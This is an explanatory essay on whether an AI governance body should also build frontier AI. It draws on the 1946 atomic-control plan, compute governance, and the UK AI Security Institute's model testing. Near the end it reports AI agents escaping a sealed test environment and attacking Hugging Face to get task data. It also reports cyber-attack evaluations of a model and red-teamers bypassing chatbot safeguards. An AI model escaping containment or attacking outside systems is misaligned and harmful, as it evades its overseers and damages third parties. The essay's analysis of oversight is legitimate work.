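# Should a body that governs AI also become a leading AI developer?

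## What the argument claims

The argument is that whoever wants to steer a powerful technology has to build it, so a body that governs artificial intelligence (AI) should also become a leading AI developer. Most industries that can do serious public harm separate these roles, with one organisation building and another writing the rules and checking that the builder follows them. In 1946, advisers to the US government made this argument at length about atomic energy in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Versions of it for AI appear in plans for international research projects, calls for state-run laboratories and the founding documents of companies that profess a public mission.

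A governance body is an organisation whose task is to set or enforce limits on a technology for the public. A government or treaty can create one, or the body can appoint itself. A leading developer builds systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time, which in AI are called frontier models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, remarked that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. A body that reached the frontier and then stopped improving its systems would therefore soon be an ordinary developer.

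Steering means changing what gets built, how fast, with what safeguards or for whose benefit, compared with what would have happened otherwise. So a laboratory that publishes a safety method a month before a rival would have has steered very little. Oversight is narrower and means checking someone's development work, with the power to demand changes or stop it. An overseer steers whenever its demands change the result, but a developer can steer without overseeing anybody, such as when competitors copy its practices.

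### The five premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Knowledge: a body that does not build the technology cannot know enough to oversee it.
2. Talent: only development work attracts and keeps the experts that oversight needs.
3. Influence: a leading developer can steer the technology, through an exclusive right, a lead over rivals or the norms it sets.
4. Feasibility: the governance body can become and remain a leading developer.
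5. Integrity: building the technology will not bend the body's judgement as an overseer.

Therefore the governance body should become a leading developer.

The knowledge premise starts from the idea that it is hard to look for something one has never heard of. The 1946 advisers reasoned that evaders in a young field will find methods inspectors do not know, so the controlling agency has to do its own research and development and be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a company version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it reports that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work, though definitions differ.) OpenAI's experience supports a weaker claim than the premise, since an outside researcher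 with full access to somebody else's model might have done the same work.

The 1946 advisers thought an agency that only policed, audited and looked for bad faith would struggle to recruit talented people, because they considered the motive such work offers "pathetically inadequate". They expected that an agency with real development to do could attract people of the calibre that had run the wartime atomic programme.

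A developer can gain influence by three routes: an exclusive right, a lead over rivals, and norms. An exclusive right needs a law or a treaty. Where only one body may lawfully carry on an activity, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed for uranium mining, any visible operation by someone else is a danger signal. Spotting such an operation is far easier than judging whether a lawful one has gone wrong. A lead over rivals gives a developer time. Ho and colleagues suggested that an international developer could give experts a head start in studying the threats that other people's systems will pose, and that it could offer its technology to states that accept rules in return. Influence through norms requires only that others follow them. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* presents the company's pursuit of leadership as something that can inspire other organisations.

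Evidence for one route does little to support another. If other companies adopt a developer's release practices, that doesn't show whether a monopoly could work. Influence can also have unwelcome effects. OpenAI takes part of the credit for vibrant competition in the field, but its own Charter warns of a competitive race that leaves no time for safety precautions.

The plan is feasible only if the body can reach the frontier of AI development and stay there. Staying there is harder to promise because the body would have to pay again for each new generation of models.

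In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* openly proposed an agency with a dual purpose, to promote the beneficial use of atomic energy and to maintain security. The advisers wanted the two functions to be inseparable in the agency's staff. They saw this as a strength, because an agency that designs its own plants can choose a process because it is easy to audit. The integrity premise assumes that wanting to use a process will never lead the agency to audit it leniently.

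None of the five premises establishes that anyone should steer AI. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer sees calls for central management or state ownership as a habit that returns with every technological revolution, each time in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. A reader who agrees with him will reject the conclusion before considering the knowledge premise.

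For everyone else the premises are logically independent, because each can fail while the others hold. The knowledge premise would fail if outside testers could learn all they need from good access to companies' models, even if the best engineers still refused to work anywhere that builds nothing, as the talent premise claims. Testing jobs might instead be prestigious and well paid, which would defeat the talent premise, while testers still lagged because the newest methods never left the laboratories. The influence premise would fail if a public laboratory built an excellent model and its rivals ignored it. If a lead would bring great influence but no parliament would pay for one, only the feasibility premise would fail.

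Integrity could also fail even if knowledge, talent, influence and feasibility all hold. An agency might have engineers who understand frontier models as well as anyone, recruit whom it likes, set the industry's pace with its releases and have a secure budget. But if its newest model does badly on a safety test a few weeks before a rival's launch, the people who spent two years building the model must decide whether to delay its release.

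The argument as it stands is unsound if any premise is false, but it needs some premises more than others. Knowledge and talent are separate grounds for claiming that overseers have to build, so someone who gives up one can rely on the other. If both are false, influence is still a reason to build. The argument cannot do without feasibility, and it can do without integrity only if the gain in steering is large enough to justify a compromised overseer. Defenders also seldom address a gap between the premises and the conclusion. A body might need to build something to understand AI and recruit talent without needing to build at the frontier.

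### What the proposal is not

The conclusion combines governing AI and developing it, two jobs that other writers keep apart. Ho and colleagues sorted the possible work of international AI bodies into eight functions, including building frontier AI, setting safety standards and monitoring compliance. They rated standard-setting a "yes" and frontier development a "maybe" as means to safe development and use, and they assigned the two to different institutions.

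Some other arrangements resemble the proposal but fall outside it. A government that funds other people's research may influence its direction, but its own staff build nothing. An agency with a small technical staff for testing examines models that companies have made. It needs skilled people and access to those models, but it doesn't need to train frontier models itself. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues sketched would be a very large version of such an agency, with its own engineers and a great deal of computing power, but it would work on advanced models obtained by agreement with leading developers.

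A public alternative to commercial models is meant to widen access, perhaps by charging less or by serving languages and regions that private firms neglect. It can do this with a model well below the frontier and without setting limits on anyone. A shareholder in a developer receives dividends and votes, but the company's managers still run the laboratory. Ownership can also bring more control. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints and removes the directors of the company it oversees, and a committee of the nonprofit can require that company to reduce risks. A parent with such powers oversees a developer, but whether it has become one itself depends on whether it also directs the building of models.

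Some existing and former institutions help to fix the boundary:

- CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, builds the great machines of its field but regulates nobody.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites but does not build reactors.
- The US Atomic Energy Commission both developed atomic energy and regulated it.
- OpenAI has a public mission but no public authority.

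Of these, only the Atomic Energy Commission fits the proposal in full. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the standard example of a dual mandate, a legal duty on one body both to promote a technology and to regulate it. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, cites it as such. But the agency is not a developer, so a body can have a dual mandate without developing the technology.

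### Conflict of interest and capture

Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture can both distort an overseer's judgement, and people often confuse them. A body has a conflict of interest when its own stake in an outcome pulls against its duty to judge that outcome. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions steadily shift in favour of another group and away from the public it serves.

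An agency that trains its own model and must also certify that model as safe has a conflict of interest because it holds both roles. The conflict exists from the first day, even if no company has ever tried to influence the agency's staff, and even if the agency later judges the model on its merits and fails it.

An agency can be captured even when it has no stake of its own. Suppose an agency builds nothing, owns nothing and tests the models of one dominant company. Its staff talk to the company's engineers every week and to the company's critics twice a year. After some years, the staff share the company's idea of a reasonable test and their rulings have shifted to match, though neither the agency nor anyone in it gains from this.

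The difference between a conflict of interest and capture matters because fixing one can leave the other in place or make it worse. Taking development away from the overseer removes the conflict of interest, but the overseer may then depend on companies for everything it knows, which is a common cause of capture. Defenders of the proposal can fairly say that an agency with its own laboratory is harder to fool. But they are then accepting a conflict of interest in exchange for some protection against capture, and they need to explain why that trade is worthwhile.

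### What building a frontier model takes

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Combining them takes skilled people. Developers first design a model, choosing its size and data, and then train it by running an enormous number of calculations as it learns from text, images or other material. Further training, including feedback from human graders, makes the model more useful. Finally, developers deploy it, often running many copies at once.

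Training takes the most compute. Large-scale work often requires thousands of specialised chips, linked together in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, and a few firms dominate key steps in making those chips. A public developer would therefore face a physical bottleneck that research talent alone cannot remove. Researchers still matter a great deal. Sastry and colleagues point out that the people who developed the Transformer, the model design behind today's large language models, had about as much data and compute as was available before. Data also costs money, and they cite an estimate of 5 billion dollars for the 2023 market in labelling data by hand.

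Falling costs help followers more than leaders. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Matching an old model therefore becomes cheap quite quickly, but staying at the frontier still takes the largest budgets, and those budgets exceed income. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, conceded that it can "look weird" for OpenAI, which he heads, to buy huge amounts of compute while its revenue is relatively small. Private investors can choose to fund such a gap, but a public body would need a treasury willing to fund it year after year.

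In late 2026 the leading AI developers are companies. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, lists among the new releases Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, two Google models and the Chinese model Qwen4 Max. It puts Astra level with Fable on one index of capabilities and three points behind on another, so the leading models are close in capability. Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time on the day the issue came out. Chinese firms are strong in open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that developers who want such a model increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek. A governance body that wanted to lead would have to catch up with all of these firms while they raced one another.

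### Three kinds of body

The argument has been made for private, national and international bodies, and the influence premise means something different for each.

OpenAI's Charter applies the argument to a private company. It states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company has no exclusive right to build AI and cannot bind its rivals, so it has to rely on a lead or on norms. OpenAI's executives now ask for more than that. Altman wrote in April 2026 that AI laboratories should not be the only ones making the key decisions about AI, and in September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements. That request makes sense only if being at the cutting edge is not enough to make other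 developers behave responsibly.

A state has the authority that a company lacks. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the US government should take the companies over because a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs. Nationalisation would be a quicker way for the state to become a leading developer, since it would acquire working laboratories with their chips and models. It could not acquire the staff in the same way, because they can resign. Any monopoly the state gave itself would also end at its borders, so it would not cover Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

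An international body could in principle close that gap. Ho and colleagues suggest a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or buy advanced AI and share it among members, but would not have a monopoly. Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium, one of the proposals in *International AI Institutions*, would run the world's only advanced AI facility while a global moratorium stopped everyone else from training systems above a set amount of compute. Dewey proposed a joint project with a monopoly over hazardous AI development, modeled on the 1946 plan for atomic energy, but admitted that it might be politically intractable.

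## The 1946 plan to control atomic energy by developing it

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare a US position for the new United Nations commission on atomic energy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives, from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. They worked on little else for seven weeks. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled that they had started far apart and ended in full agreement. They offered their plan as "a place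 to begin" and left many questions to the diplomats.

The consultants started from a declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada that the bomb's power was unprecedented, that there was no adequate military defence against it and that no single nation could keep a monopoly on it. Only the United States had bombs at the time, but in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the consultants expected that position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. They therefore designed a system for a world in which several countries could build the bomb.

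### Why inspection was not enough

Like most people who took up the problem, the consultants first considered inspection. Nations would promise not to make bombs, keep their own mines and reactors for peaceful work, and let international inspectors check. But peaceful and military work involve most of the same steps. A reactor that produces heat for a power station also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so an inspector cannot tell from the reactor what its owner intends.

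Inspectors would therefore have to follow the material through every stage from mine to weapon. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives one estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. They would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

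An agency with enough money might have solved those problems by hiring, but the consultants considered rivalry between nations a fatal objection. A treaty that lets every nation run reactors gives each one grounds to suspect the others of cheating, and a nation that suspects cheating has a reason to start its own secret programme. Inspectors sent to calm these fears would constantly be questioning their hosts' good faith. The consultants unanimously concluded that agreements resting on inspection alone offered no prospect of security, though they still wanted inspection as part of a larger system.

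Military planners had similar doubts. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*, a top-secret paper from early 1946, they warned that a state could divert small amounts of material over a long period without inspectors noticing, that 99 per cent effectiveness was no guarantee, and that no great power was likely to trust the reports of foreign inspectors. But they did not propose that the inspectors should build reactors. They saw a world state as the only final solution and considered it unattainable for the time being.

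### What the Authority would own, run, license and inspect

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It alone would carry on the dangerous activities, meaning those that were or could become steps towards a bomb, and it would leave the rest to nations and their citizens. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divides the work roughly like this:

| Activity | Who would do it | How the Authority would keep watch |
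|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority alone | Geological surveys of the whole world, repeated as knowledge improved |
| Plutonium-producing reactors and uranium separation plants | The Authority alone | It would design, own and operate them |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority alone | It would aim to remain the best-informed body in the field |
| Research reactors, isotope reactors and, later, safer power reactors | Nations and private bodies, under licence | Approval of designs, leased fuel and visits by its engineers |
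| Other research | Anyone | Contact and exchanges of staff between laboratories |

The Authority would own the ore it mined and the plutonium it made, even after handing them to others. Licensed reactors would run on leased fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or altered to make it unsuitable for bombs. The lease would give the Authority's staff a right of entry. The Authority would also check that a power reactor had no place where the operator could insert fresh uranium or thorium to make new bomb material.

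Because the Authority would control ore and fuel, it would need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. Elsewhere the inspector would often be a visiting engineer who observed the operators' work while helping them with their reactor. The consultants expected this to work far better than direct inspection. They suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to open the site. They didn't say what would happen if the government refused.

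### Why the controller should build

The exclusive right was meant to solve the problem of proving intent. In the consultants' example, a state opens a uranium mine and announces that the ore is for power stations.

If nations may mine under inspection, opening a mine is lawful and gives inspectors very little evidence of a weapons program. They have to follow the ore to the refinery, the refined metal to the reactor and the plutonium that comes out of it, and compare the quantities at each step. If some material is missing, the state can blame bad bookkeeping or waste. The inspectors then have to show that it went towards a bomb, which may already exist by the time they can do so.

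If only the Authority may mine, a state breaks the law as soon as it starts digging. Inspectors need to show only that someone other than the Authority is running a mine, and don't have to find out where the ore is going. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a mine a "red light". An unauthorised reactor would be a similar warning, and interference with one of the Authority's own plants would be the clearest.

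Discovering a mine is stronger evidence that a state is arming if states are forbidden to mine. The discovery multiplies the odds that the state is arming by the chance that an arming state would open a mine, divided by the chance that a peaceful state would. Where mining is lawful, peaceful states that want nuclear power open mines too, so this ratio is close to 1. Where it is unlawful and the Authority supplies fuel, peaceful states have hardly any reason to mine. To use invented figures, if 80 per cent of arming states but only 1 per cent of peaceful states would open a mine, the discovery multiplies the odds by 80.

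Under the plan, someone would still have to find a secret mine. The consultants admitted that a determined state could hide one operation through camouflage or a remote location, but they believed the whole effort, from mine to bomb, would be too large for any state to conceal.

The danger signal depends on forbidding everyone else to build, which doesn't strictly require the controller to build anything. If a treaty forbade everyone to mine uranium, a new mine would be just as alarming. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants rejected a proposal to abandon atomic energy altogether because they thought nobody could suppress the search for knowledge and because they wanted the benefits, including power, research and possibly cancer treatment. Peaceful states would also have more reason to break a total ban than a monopoly that supplied them with fuel. So the step from "nobody else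 may build" to "the controller must build" depends on wanting the technology. A reader who would rather that nobody built the most dangerous AI systems can accept the danger-signal argument and still see no need for a public developer.

The knowledge argument does require the controller to develop the technology itself, because the consultants expected an agency that only policed it to fall behind very quickly. They pointed to the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, which were enormous and used huge amounts of power. They wrote that such plants might always be large, but that no law of nature required it. If somebody found a compact method, inspectors trained to look for enormous buildings would miss the plants that used it.

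The consultants applied this reasoning even to weapons. They thought the Authority had to study atomic explosives itself to know where to draw the line between safe and dangerous work. The body responsible for preventing atomic war would thus have had the world's only lawful bomb laboratory. The consultants thought a ban on such research would be hard to enforce and would leave everybody dangerously ignorant, and they ruled out leaving the research to rival nations.

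Their argument about talent was weaker. They wrote that a purely negative job of detecting and suppressing might attract the sort of man who had joined the squads that enforced Prohibition. Development work offered a place "on the ground floor" of a growing enterprise, and they noted that the airlines had recruited able young people with that kind of prospect. They were comparing an unusually unpopular form of policing with an unusually glamorous industry. Their guess about motives is reasonable, but they offered no evidence that a well-paid inspectorate with interesting technical work would fail to recruit able people.

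The knowledge and talent arguments would apply to a developer with competitors, but the danger signal argument would not. An AI company or national laboratory today can't treat a rival's training run as a warning of bad intent, because the rival is allowed to train models.

### Guarding against the Authority

An agency that owned all the world's plutonium would itself be a danger, and much of the chapter on organisation in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* deals with this problem. The consultants mainly worried that a country might seize the Authority's plants. They didn't think the Authority could defend a plant against the country it was in, and they expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token.

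The consultants proposed that the charter include a plan for spreading reactors, separation plants and stockpiles among different countries so that none gained an advantage. If one nation seized the facilities on its territory, other nations would have similar ones on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb-grade material as small as it sensibly could and choose plant designs that made misuse difficult. The consultants estimated that, with these precautions, a nation would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war, which would give its neighbours time to respond.

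The arrangement had an economic drawback, because countries would get large reactors on strategic grounds, regardless of how much power they needed. Each country could choose the site within its borders and take over the electricity as it left the plant.

The consultants looked to the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, for ordinary supervision of the Authority, much as committees of the US Congress approve budgets and hold investigations. Staff would come from many countries, and the Authority would take on no more activities than security required. But the consultants had also argued that an agency that doesn't build reactors cannot know enough to oversee those who do. By that reasoning, the Security Council could not know enough to oversee the Authority. The consultants discussed neither this problem nor whether engineers would be slow to report faults in a reactor they had designed.

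They were open about other gaps. They left it to negotiators to decide:

- who would redraw the line between safe and dangerous activities when knowledge changed;
- how much to pay nations and private owners for the mines and ore the Authority took over;
- who would finance the Authority at the start, and how it would share out fuel and plants;
- in what order the United States would give up its secrets, its plants and its bombs.

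The last point mattered most to other governments. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, and the American plants and stockpiles would pass to it, or close, in later stages. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work, only at some later stage. The consultants reassured American readers that the country would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed. A Soviet reader could conclude that a collapse would leave the Soviet Union at a disadvantage.

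### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the American position. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, writes that Baruch resented the report's publication because he did not want to be a messenger boy for other people's policy. When he spoke at the United Nations on 14 June 1946, he kept from the report the international agency, its control over dangerous activities and its duty to stay at the front of research. He added punishments for specified violations, such as making or possessing an atomic weapon, and proposed that no member of the Security Council could veto these punishments.

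Baruch was addressing a gap in the consultants' plan, which would have given clear warning of a violation but left the response to other nations, acting alone or together. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto a response, even when the violator was itself or an ally, and the Joint Chiefs had warned early in the year that the veto would probably prevent sanctions.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal, which reversed the order of the American plan. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and a system of control would follow. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have had to disarm before anyone could check on the others. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to give up independent development and open its territory while the United States still held its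 bombs. Gromyko also rejected any weakening of the veto, and in July he said that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

On 31 December 1946 the UN commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members had approved it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. The Council could not agree and sent the matter back to the commission. A second report in September 1947 again had ten votes, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. One point still in dispute was whether the Authority should have the right to do research on atomic weapons, which the consultants had considered essential to its competence. The commission admitted an impasse in May 1948. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports. The General Assembly suspended the talks in November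 1949, after the Soviet Union had exploded a nuclear device.

The Authority never operated, so the plan's failure provides no direct evidence about whether an exclusive right would have produced clear warnings, whether developers make better overseers, whether scientists would have joined, or how the Authority's engineers would have judged their own plants. The commission's scientific committee had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible, though Wu notes that it did not consider political feasibility.

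The record is much more informative on politics. Exclusive development needs the consent of every state that could build the technology, and consent is hardest to get from the state that is behind. The consultants had rejected inspection because rivals would not trust one another, but their alternative required far more from those rivals, including ownership of their mines and entry for foreign geologists. Wu quotes a historian's judgement that the Soviet government treated Western ignorance of its real condition as one of its greatest assets. Such a government had strong reasons to refuse inspectors, and even stronger reasons to refuse a body that would own its mines. This counts against the feasibility premise, at least where the governance body needs a worldwide monopoly.

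Later experience also casts some doubt on the consultants' dismissal of inspection. States kept their own reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the agency and that it is remarkably successful by most assessments. But its job is smaller than the one the consultants had in mind, because its inspectors have never had to guarantee that the great powers possess no bombs, which was the task in 1946.

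### From uranium to chips

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often have different histories in mind. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China called for a programme to race for advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites this as one example of a comparison now common in government rhetoric. The 1946 plan was meant to end such a race by giving the dangerous work to a single body acting for all nations. The consultants' arguments about knowledge and talent could also support a national laboratory meant to beat China, but their argument about the danger signal applies only to a plan for removing national rivalry.

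Belfield thinks the nuclear comparison is useful because training a frontier model takes physical resources that governments can find and count. He uses the comparison to design an inspection agency, export rules and a joint project among allies. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Their disagreement is easier to judge by considering one feature of the comparison at a time.

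*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considered atomic energy manageable because it depended on uranium, and said control would be vastly more difficult if the energy could come from clay or iron. AI compares well in this respect. Belfield points out that each type of equipment on the main international list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

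But the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. At the rate that Ho and colleagues cited, about tenfold every two years, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 100 of the same chips in four years. Controlling chips could therefore work fairly well for the newest models while older capabilities became harder to control. A controller would have to keep tightening its limits or accept that older dangerous models had become easy to make.

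**Visible plants and data centres.** Large training runs are hard to hide. Belfield projected in 2024 that by 2030 a single run could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. He acknowledged that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training over many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed.

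The 1946 plan depended on more than visibility, however. An unauthorised uranium mine would have been a clear warning sign because nobody except the Authority could lawfully run one. Data centres have thousands of lawful uses, and the same chips that train a model can answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations. An overseer would therefore have to work out what a data centre's owner intends, which is the same problem that inspectors of reactors faced. One method that Belfield describes would send coded challenges to random chips and look for late replies, which reveal that a chip is busy but not what it is doing. To make violations as obvious as an unauthorised mine, a treaty would have to forbid everyone except the Authority to assemble more than a certain number of chips, which would also prevent a great deal of ordinary computing.

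**Trained models can be copied.** An inspector can detect a theft of plutonium by weighing what is left, but a thief who copies a trained model leaves the original in place. As AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out, companies also have good commercial reasons to make their models widely available. Belfield replies that the finished model may be intangible but the process of making it isn't, so governments can control the training run. This is a good answer for models that don't exist yet, but it offers little help with open-weight models or those that have already leaked.

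Copying also undermines the consultants' protection against seizure. They counted on anyone who seized a plant needing a year or more to make a useful number of weapons. Someone who steals a finished AI model can run it as soon as they have suitable computers, possibly the same day. Placing AI laboratories in several countries might still reassure governments that nobody had an advantage, but every site with a copy of the model would be another place to steal it from.

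The line between safe and dangerous work would also be harder to draw for AI. AI Frontiers notes that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually. The consultants already expected trouble drawing the line near the middle of their scale, where most of an AI authority's work would fall.

**Private companies already lead AI development.** In 1946, by contrast, uranium had little commercial use, and the US government had started and run the whole atomic project. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this the crucial difference from AI. The consultants could leave compensation to later negotiations because there was little to compensate. An exclusive AI developer would have to take over, close or buy some of the most valuable companies in the world, and their customers would object too.

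Political will may also be weaker now. A *Foreign Affairs* essay on the analogy, summarised in Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне* ("Luck may run out"), argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn its risks from theory into indisputable fact. The 1946 negotiations failed even though they came after Hiroshima.

Gibbons agrees that the comparison shows how dangerous it is to leave enormous decisions to one person. But she objects that a US president is elected and can be impeached, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors and shareholders. She wants oversight and rules that apply to every developer, which does not require a public developer. Her objection would apply equally to a company that claimed to govern AI by leading its development.

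Her strongest evidence concerns custody. In War on the Rocks she contrasts nuclear weapons, which elaborate measures keep "safe, secure, and under positive control", with AI products, which companies make money by spreading. She also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task.

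The consultants believed that dangerous atomic work would be far less dangerous if an international organisation did it instead of competing nations, because the danger came mainly from rivalry. Plutonium stays in storage until somebody moves it, but advanced AI systems may be able to break out of a test run by their own developer. If they can, giving all the work to one trustworthy body would remove the rivalry but not that danger.

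## Whether an overseer must build in order to understand and recruit

The 1946 consultants expected an agency that built nothing to fall behind the technology and recruit badly, but they had no such agency to study. Several governments now have such agencies for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, announced in November 2023, tests companies' frontier models. If an overseer has to build, we should expect the institute's findings to be shallow or late and good researchers to avoid working there.

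### The British institute and its American counterpart

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a feature from the New York Times, reports that the institute has roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute is therefore an imperfect test of the knowledge premise, because although it builds no frontier models, some of its senior people learned their trade at companies that do.

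The institute is well funded for a body of its kind. The Star reports £360 million in government funding, and Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Its legal position is much weaker. The institute has no regulatory power, and it sees models before release only because developers have signed voluntary agreements. When a parliamentarian asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Her successor on the subject described the institute's role as building an evidence base for government decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A House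 of Commons committee has since asked ministers whether voluntary commitments are still enough. For now the institute can't demand changes or stop anyone's work, so it examines developers without overseeing them. Its record is evidence of how much an outsider can learn, but not of how well an outsider with legal powers would use that knowledge.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the federal standards agency NIST and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also describes voluntary agreements with developers and says the centre is in charge of unclassified evaluations. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements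 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the American centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British centre's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. In June Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had received an order to stop. An executive order that month had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The US government may therefore know much more than the centre publishes.

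Neither body builds frontier models, yet one publishes regularly and the other no longer does. Funding, steady leadership and permission to publish explain the difference better than experience of building does. Two cases can't settle whether an overseer must build, but a government that wants a better-informed evaluator can first improve those three conditions, which costs less than starting a laboratory.

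### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public for fear it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

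The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on two kinds of test. In the shorter kind, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The longer test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In each attempt at this test, a model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes.

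Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the newer version did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, a chart from the institute shows GPT-5.5-Cyber, another OpenAI model, reaching the final stage of the 32-step attack in its best attempts.

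Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good at the 32-step attack, chance alone would split their nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six more than a third of the time. The second simulation is better evidence of progress because no earlier model, including the April version of Mythos, had completed it.

The institute also acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that its tests did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once the model had access to a network, but declined to say whether well-defended ones were at risk.

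These findings are substantial and timely. They required expertise, but mostly in computer security, and a person can know how intruders move through a company's network without ever having trained a language model. In the technology the 1946 consultants were dealing with, the skills needed to build something and to recognise it overlapped much more, since someone who could design a uranium separation plant was the obvious person to spot a hidden one. In AI, biologists are the people best able to judge whether a model's advice on anthrax would work.

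Building models didn't make the developers' own testing complete either. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own safety teams, with whatever advantages building gives. Yet The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its red team, the staff who simulate attacks, needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

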